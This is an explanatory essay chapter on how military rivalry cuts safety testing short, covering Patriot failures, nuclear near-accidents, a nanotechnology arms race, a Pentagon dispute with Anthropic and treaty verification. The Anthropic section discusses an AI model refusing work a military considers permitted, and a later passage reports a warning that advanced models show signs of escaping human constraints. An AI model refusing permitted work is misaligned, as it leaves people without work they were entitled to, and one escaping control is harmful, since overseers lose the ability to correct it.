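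### What an enemy does to a test

A military that lets outsiders test a weapon risks showing its enemy where the weapon is weak, so it has a good reason to keep reviewers out. The same secrecy lets it hide accidents. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The laboratory's work violated a treaty, so officials blamed contaminated meat. Boris Yeltsin, by then Russia's president, acknowledged thirteen years later that the military was responsible.

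War also limits what a test can show. Makers of self-driving cars can try them on public roads, but as Richard Danzig, a former U.S. Navy secretary, points out in Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI* (2018), military testers can't reproduce what a real enemy will do. A targeting system that misreads one image in a million would pass almost any practical test on random images, but an enemy who discovered a pattern that fools it could paint that pattern on every truck. The rule that *n* test runs without a failure limit the failure rate to 3/*n* does not apply when an opponent chooses the cases.

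Even without a clever enemy, soldiers use equipment in ways its testers did not expect. The U.S. Army's Patriot air-defense system was meant to run for a few hours in one place and then move. In the 1991 Gulf War, a battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, ran for about 100 hours without a restart. A 1992 report by the U.S. General Accounting Office found that a tiny rounding error had by then put the system's clock off by a third of a second, so the radar searched more than half a kilometer from the right place for an incoming Scud missile. The Scud killed 28 American soldiers. The Army had already written a correction, which reached Dhahran the next day.

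A commander who remembers Dhahran will not want to wait for more trials. Suppose a new defensive system would save 20 soldiers a month, and six more months of testing would remove a 1% chance of an accident that kills 5,000 people. 120 soldiers would die during the wait, and the testing would save 50 people on average, so the commander would be right to use the system now. But if the accident could kill a billion people, a 1% chance amounts to ten million expected deaths. Fielding weapons early makes sense for most weapons, but it would be disastrous for one that could cause an accident of that size.

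### Why the leader has accidents too

Danzig made a more general argument in *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organization. The United States seeks better technology than its rivals partly to deter them from attacking, but deterrence only affects decisions to attack and does not prevent accidents. Complex, poorly understood systems will have accidents, and rivals usually copy a new technology soon after it appears, often with weaker safety standards and less money to spend on safety.

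Automated weapons from different militaries might also interact badly, and the number of pairs that could do so grows faster than the number of militaries. Two militaries form one pair, five form ten, and ten form 45. A country could therefore test its own weapons well and still face a growing risk because other countries followed its lead in adopting them.

Danzig expects little help from keeping a "human in the loop", a person who must approve what the machine proposes. That person usually sees the battle through the machine's sensors and software. Breaking Defense describes how, during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot system misclassified a British jet as a threat and its operators did not act in time to override the decision to fire. Both crewmen died. The Army then ordered its batteries to turn off automatic mode, but one unit misunderstood an order and turned it back on, and a U.S.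 Navy pilot also died.

Danzig does not estimate how large these risks are, and says that nobody can do so reliably. Military superiority could also reduce the risks, because a military far ahead of its rivals could use its lead for testing, just as a team with a longer lead can take more precautions in the race model discussed earlier. This would work only if rivals copied slowly and the leader valued safety more than a still longer lead. One practical step is to use a checklist from IARPA, the U.S. intelligence agencies' research arm, which Danzig's report reproduces. Before starting a program, its managers must consider how soon a competitor could turn the technology into a weapon, and whether they would regret developing it if someone stole it.

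### Arsenals that double in fifteen minutes

Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, argued in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997) that molecular manufacturing could make military haste much worse. He considered two rivals with roughly equal technology and resources, both with factories based on machines that copy themselves, perhaps every 15 minutes. At that rate, a rival that starts one copying cycle late has half as many machines as the other, and one that starts three hours late has about one four-thousandth as many. The gap would close once both ran short of materials and energy, but Gubrud thought that even a lead of a few to one might be enough for a successful surprise attack.

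Striking first would also become more attractive. Missile submarines helped keep the Cold War stable because an attacker could not find them all. Gubrud expected swarms of tiny sensors to make hiding impossible. He also expected rival machines to fill the oceans and near-Earth orbit, where they would be intermingled. As their numbers grew, opposing machines would be closer together, and an order to attack would take effect sooner. An order to fire back can travel no faster than light, so an attack that began everywhere at once might succeed before the victim could respond. Each side would know the other could do this. The economist Thomas Schelling had already studied, in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), how a small fear of attack might grow as each side worries about what the other fears.

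Bostrom used Gubrud's argument to explain why nanotechnology would still be dangerous even if defenses against terrorists existed. On this view, two evenly matched rivals would keep building weapons until a crisis started a war. Bostrom added that foreseeing such an arms race does not prevent it, since people foresaw the nuclear arms race.

A race like this would leave no time for testing, since six months of trials would span about 17,000 copying cycles. It would also reward engineers for leaving out safeguards such as dependence on a special feedstock. The most advanced machines in Gubrud's account take their materials directly from the environment and build whatever facilities they need. A military engineer who cared only about speed could therefore end up building something close to the free-living replicator that the Foresight rules forbid.

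Gubrud saw little use for replicators as weapons in themselves. He thought a self-copying germ that killed people would endanger its makers, would probably be easy to defend against, and would not stop an enemy whose machines could fight without people. If he is right, the more likely accident is the escape of a machine built to make other weapons quickly.

All of this is theory, and the timetable looks too short. At Drexler's figure of 100 megajoules per kilogram, building a million tonnes of weapons, about the mass of ten large aircraft carriers, would release more energy than all American power stations generate in two days. A country that also had to build the power supply would need longer. Gubrud himself expected nuclear weapons to remain a strong deterrent until nanotechnology was highly refined. But even a buildup that took weeks instead of hours would be far too fast for ordinary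 testing.

### When danger is useful

Militaries usually want their own weapons to be safe. Schelling (1980) described an exception in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. A nuclear power can't convincingly threaten to start a war that would destroy both itself and its rival, but it can create a risk of one. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". For example, if you and I are in a rowing boat and I threaten to drown us both unless you row, you won't believe me. If I start rocking the boat so that it might tip over, you may pick up the oars.

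His ideal version is a box that spins a roulette wheel once a day and sets off a total war if a certain number comes up. Its owner can't turn the box off until the rival gives in. The chance of war has to be small because the owner shares the danger, and a much higher chance might destroy both countries before the rival had time to comply. At 1% a week, for example, the risk of war reaches about 10% after ten weeks and 41% after a year.

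A government that relies on such a threat has a reason to avoid thorough testing and repair, because they would remove the risk that puts pressure on its rival. But this reason applies only to dangers that the rival knows about and can end by giving way. A hidden fault in a weapon puts no pressure on the rival, so Schelling's argument does not excuse failing to look for one.

In *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023), the political scientists Pauly and McDermott argue that chance alone does not start a nuclear war. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and Soviet forces shot down another over Cuba without permission from Moscow. Leaders still had to choose how to respond, and they chose not to escalate. Pauly and McDermott think the danger comes from people who may choose badly when angry or afraid.

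That seems right for missiles that wait for an order. They make an exception for a doomsday machine, which would retaliate automatically. A self-replicating weapon or an AI with authority to return fire could resemble one. Once either was released, leaders might have no choice left to make.

### How militaries handled nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons provide the longest record of soldiers handling something that must never go off by mistake. The political scientist Scott Sagan searched American archives for near-accidents and published the results in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). His chapter in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* summarizes three near-accidents from the Cuban Missile Crisis.

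At Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, the Air Force put nuclear warheads on nine of ten test missiles, then launched the tenth over the Pacific at 4 a.m. on October 26 because a test was scheduled. It did so without further orders from political leaders, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010). The Soviet Union had no early-warning satellite that could have seen the launch. At Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, officers rigged their missiles so that they could launch them on their own, and someone later altered the evidence to hide this from higher authorities. Two days after the Vandenberg launch, the air defense command heard that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. Only when no explosion occurred did the staff discover that a radar operator had loaded a test tape simulating an attack.

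Sagan found that the military did not change the relevant procedures after any of these incidents, and that it repeated many of the same dangerous operations during an alert in 1973. He thinks large organizations are inherently prone to this, because blaming an operator is easier than changing a procedure and protects senior people. Operators know this, so they avoid reporting mistakes.

Extra safeguards can also create new dangers. The Air Force kept a bomber carrying hydrogen bombs circling above its radar base at Thule in Greenland so that it could confirm any attack on the base. If the bomber had crashed there and one of its bombs had exploded, the explosion would have looked like an attack. A bomber did crash near the base in 1968, but without a nuclear explosion.

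In a review of Eric Schlosser's book *Command and Control*, Blair (2014) reports that Schlosser obtained a document listing at least 1,200 American nuclear weapons involved in incidents between 1950 and 1968. The full record is still secret.

Others see the same history as a success. Rowan (2015), in *A Perfect Record*, points out that no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident, despite the close calls. Kenneth Waltz, who argues against Sagan in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, thinks nuclear states will take good care of their weapons because they have every incentive to. Militaries can also be very reliable at other dangerous work. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, studied aircraft carriers, where crews launch and land jets on a crowded, moving deck. They found nearly the opposite of what happened at Malmstrom: even the lowest-ranking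 sailor on deck was allowed and expected to stop flight operations on seeing a danger, and would not be punished for a false alarm.

Militaries also learn from some accidents. In 1980 a dropped socket pierced a Titan II missile in Arkansas, and the missile later exploded and threw its nine-megaton warhead out of the silo. Sagan writes in *On the Brink* (The American Scholar) that the Air Force blamed a mechanic who had died, but that this and other accidents led to safer fuel, less sensitive explosives and better devices to prevent accidental detonation. Senior Air Force people had often opposed such devices because they feared the devices would make weapons less ready to fire.

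Unlike keepers of nuclear weapons, carrier crews can practice thousands of landings, see their mistakes at once and usually survive them. The world has accumulated roughly two million weapon-years, counting one per warhead per year, without an accidental nuclear detonation. That is reassuring, but like a series of clean test runs, it proves less than it seems to. If the risk had been constant and independent, this record would support an upper limit of about 1.5 accidental detonations per million weapon-years. With some 12,000 warheads today, that limit still allows one about every 55 years.

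### Washington, Beijing and military AI

The Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, as revised in January 2023, calls for realistic tests against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures, and for further tests after changes to a system. Senior officials must review most weapons that can choose and attack targets without further human action, once before development and again before use. But the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) cites a warning by the researchers Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn that the riskiest periods come immediately after AI makes a new capability possible. Military need may also seem most urgent during those periods.

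The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is about who may limit what a military AI does. According to the company's account in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy, and in September it insisted on having the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In March 2026 the Pentagon used two laws to designate the company a supply-chain risk, which barred contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

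In August a federal judge in California struck down one of the designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, ruling that it was retaliation for the company's criticism. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon had reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work that the department considered necessary and permitted by contract, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The judges did not doubt the company's good intentions but considered them legally irrelevant. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. In October Anthropic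 asked the full appeals court to reconsider. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it will probably agree to do so.

The majority's concern is serious, because a commander has to know that a system won't refuse an order in the middle of a battle. But a developer may restrict a use because its own tests show that the model isn't reliable enough. If a company can lose its military business by admitting this, the next supplier has a reason to say nothing. This is a prediction, and the ruling doesn't stop the Pentagon from doing its own tests. A Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers could help reveal problems.

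Officials in both Washington and Beijing cite foreign progress as a reason to move quickly, so each side's efforts to keep up give the other more reason to hurry. Reuters reported in November 2026 that Donald Trump did not mind guardrails on AI, provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. China's 2017 national AI plan called AI a new focus of international competition, cited other countries' strategies, and set a goal of leading the world by 2030.

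The rivals also share a concern about losing control of AI. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on global AI governance. It warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a research organization, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The warning is probably more than a message to foreigners, because *Qiushi* is written largely for the Party's own officials. Still, the essay doesn't commit China to a policy, and a country that is behind in AI might want its rival to slow down.

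### What rivals could agree on and check

Enemies can share an interest in avoiding accidents. In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other about nuclear accidents that might lead to war, and to give advance notice of missile tests in the other's direction. Danzig recommends similar reporting systems and joint emergency plans for newer technologies, because an AI system or pathogen that one country releases by accident could harm others.

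Sharing safety methods is harder than sharing warnings. Sagan notes that military leaders don't like to discuss their safety problems with foreigners, because it exposes their weaknesses. He favors sharing technology that makes weapons safer without making them quicker to use, but warns that even this could encourage a country to keep a large arsenal on high alert. With AI, advice on sealing a test environment would give a rival little military advantage, but a better way to make models follow instructions would also make them better weapons.

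Promises to limit or delay dangerous work also need checks, but neither side will accept a check that reveals its secrets. This problem can sometimes be solved. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston described a way to confirm that a nuclear warhead is genuine without learning its design. The owner first secretly loads each detector in a set with a count, and an inspector then fires neutrons through the warhead at the detectors. Each count is chosen so that the neutrons passing through a genuine warhead will bring it up to a fixed total. If the total is 1,000 and a genuine warhead would let 300 neutrons reach one detector, the owner loads that detector with 700. With a genuine warhead, every detector ends at 1,000 and the inspector learns nothing about the warhead's shape, while a fake produces an uneven pattern.

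The owner could try to cheat by loading the detectors to suit a fake warhead. The inspector therefore also has a warhead known to be genuine, and chooses at random which set of detectors to use with which warhead. An owner who cheats has a 50% chance of passing each round, and less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing ten.

Something similar might work for large AI training runs. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally record a short code calculated from the model in training. Inspectors could use these codes to check a developer's account of how it trained the model, without the model being published. Inspectors would also need to know where the chips are, and large sites are easier to find. If each chip and its cooling use 1.4 kilowatts, 100,000 chips draw 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. A thousand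 chips draw 1.4 megawatts and could be in an ordinary building.

Small nanotechnology laboratories would be much harder to check:

| | Large AI training runs | Small nanotechnology laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Signs visible from outside | Power use, cooling equipment, chip deliveries | Perhaps purchases of special instruments |
| What inspectors might confirm | How much computing a developer used, and when | That a particular machine stops without its special feedstock |
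| What could stay hidden | Poor testing, small runs, copies of finished models | A different machine in another room |

Bostrom points out that nanotechnology needs neither scarce materials nor the large, recognizable plants that make nuclear weapons programs easier to find. A weapons program that is hard to find can continue despite a ban and cause an accident. The 1972 treaty that banned biological weapons had no system of inspections, and the Soviet Union went on developing them in secret, which led to the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk. In *Nanotechnology and Mass Destruction*, Howard (2002) called for an "Inner Space Treaty" to deal with weapons based on nanotechnology, but violations of such a treaty would also be hard to detect.

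Gubrud was more hopeful about states letting each other monitor their territory for the mass production of weapons, or for the facilities it would require. This might prevent the arms race he feared, but it couldn't detect a project as small as building a single replicator, which could be enough to start a laboratory accident.

He also argued that countries should set up controls while they are at peace, because they are unlikely to admit inspectors once an arms race is under way. There is still time to do this for nanotechnology, since nobody has built a replicator. But AI companies keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, so inspectors who watch only the largest data centers will gradually miss more of this training.
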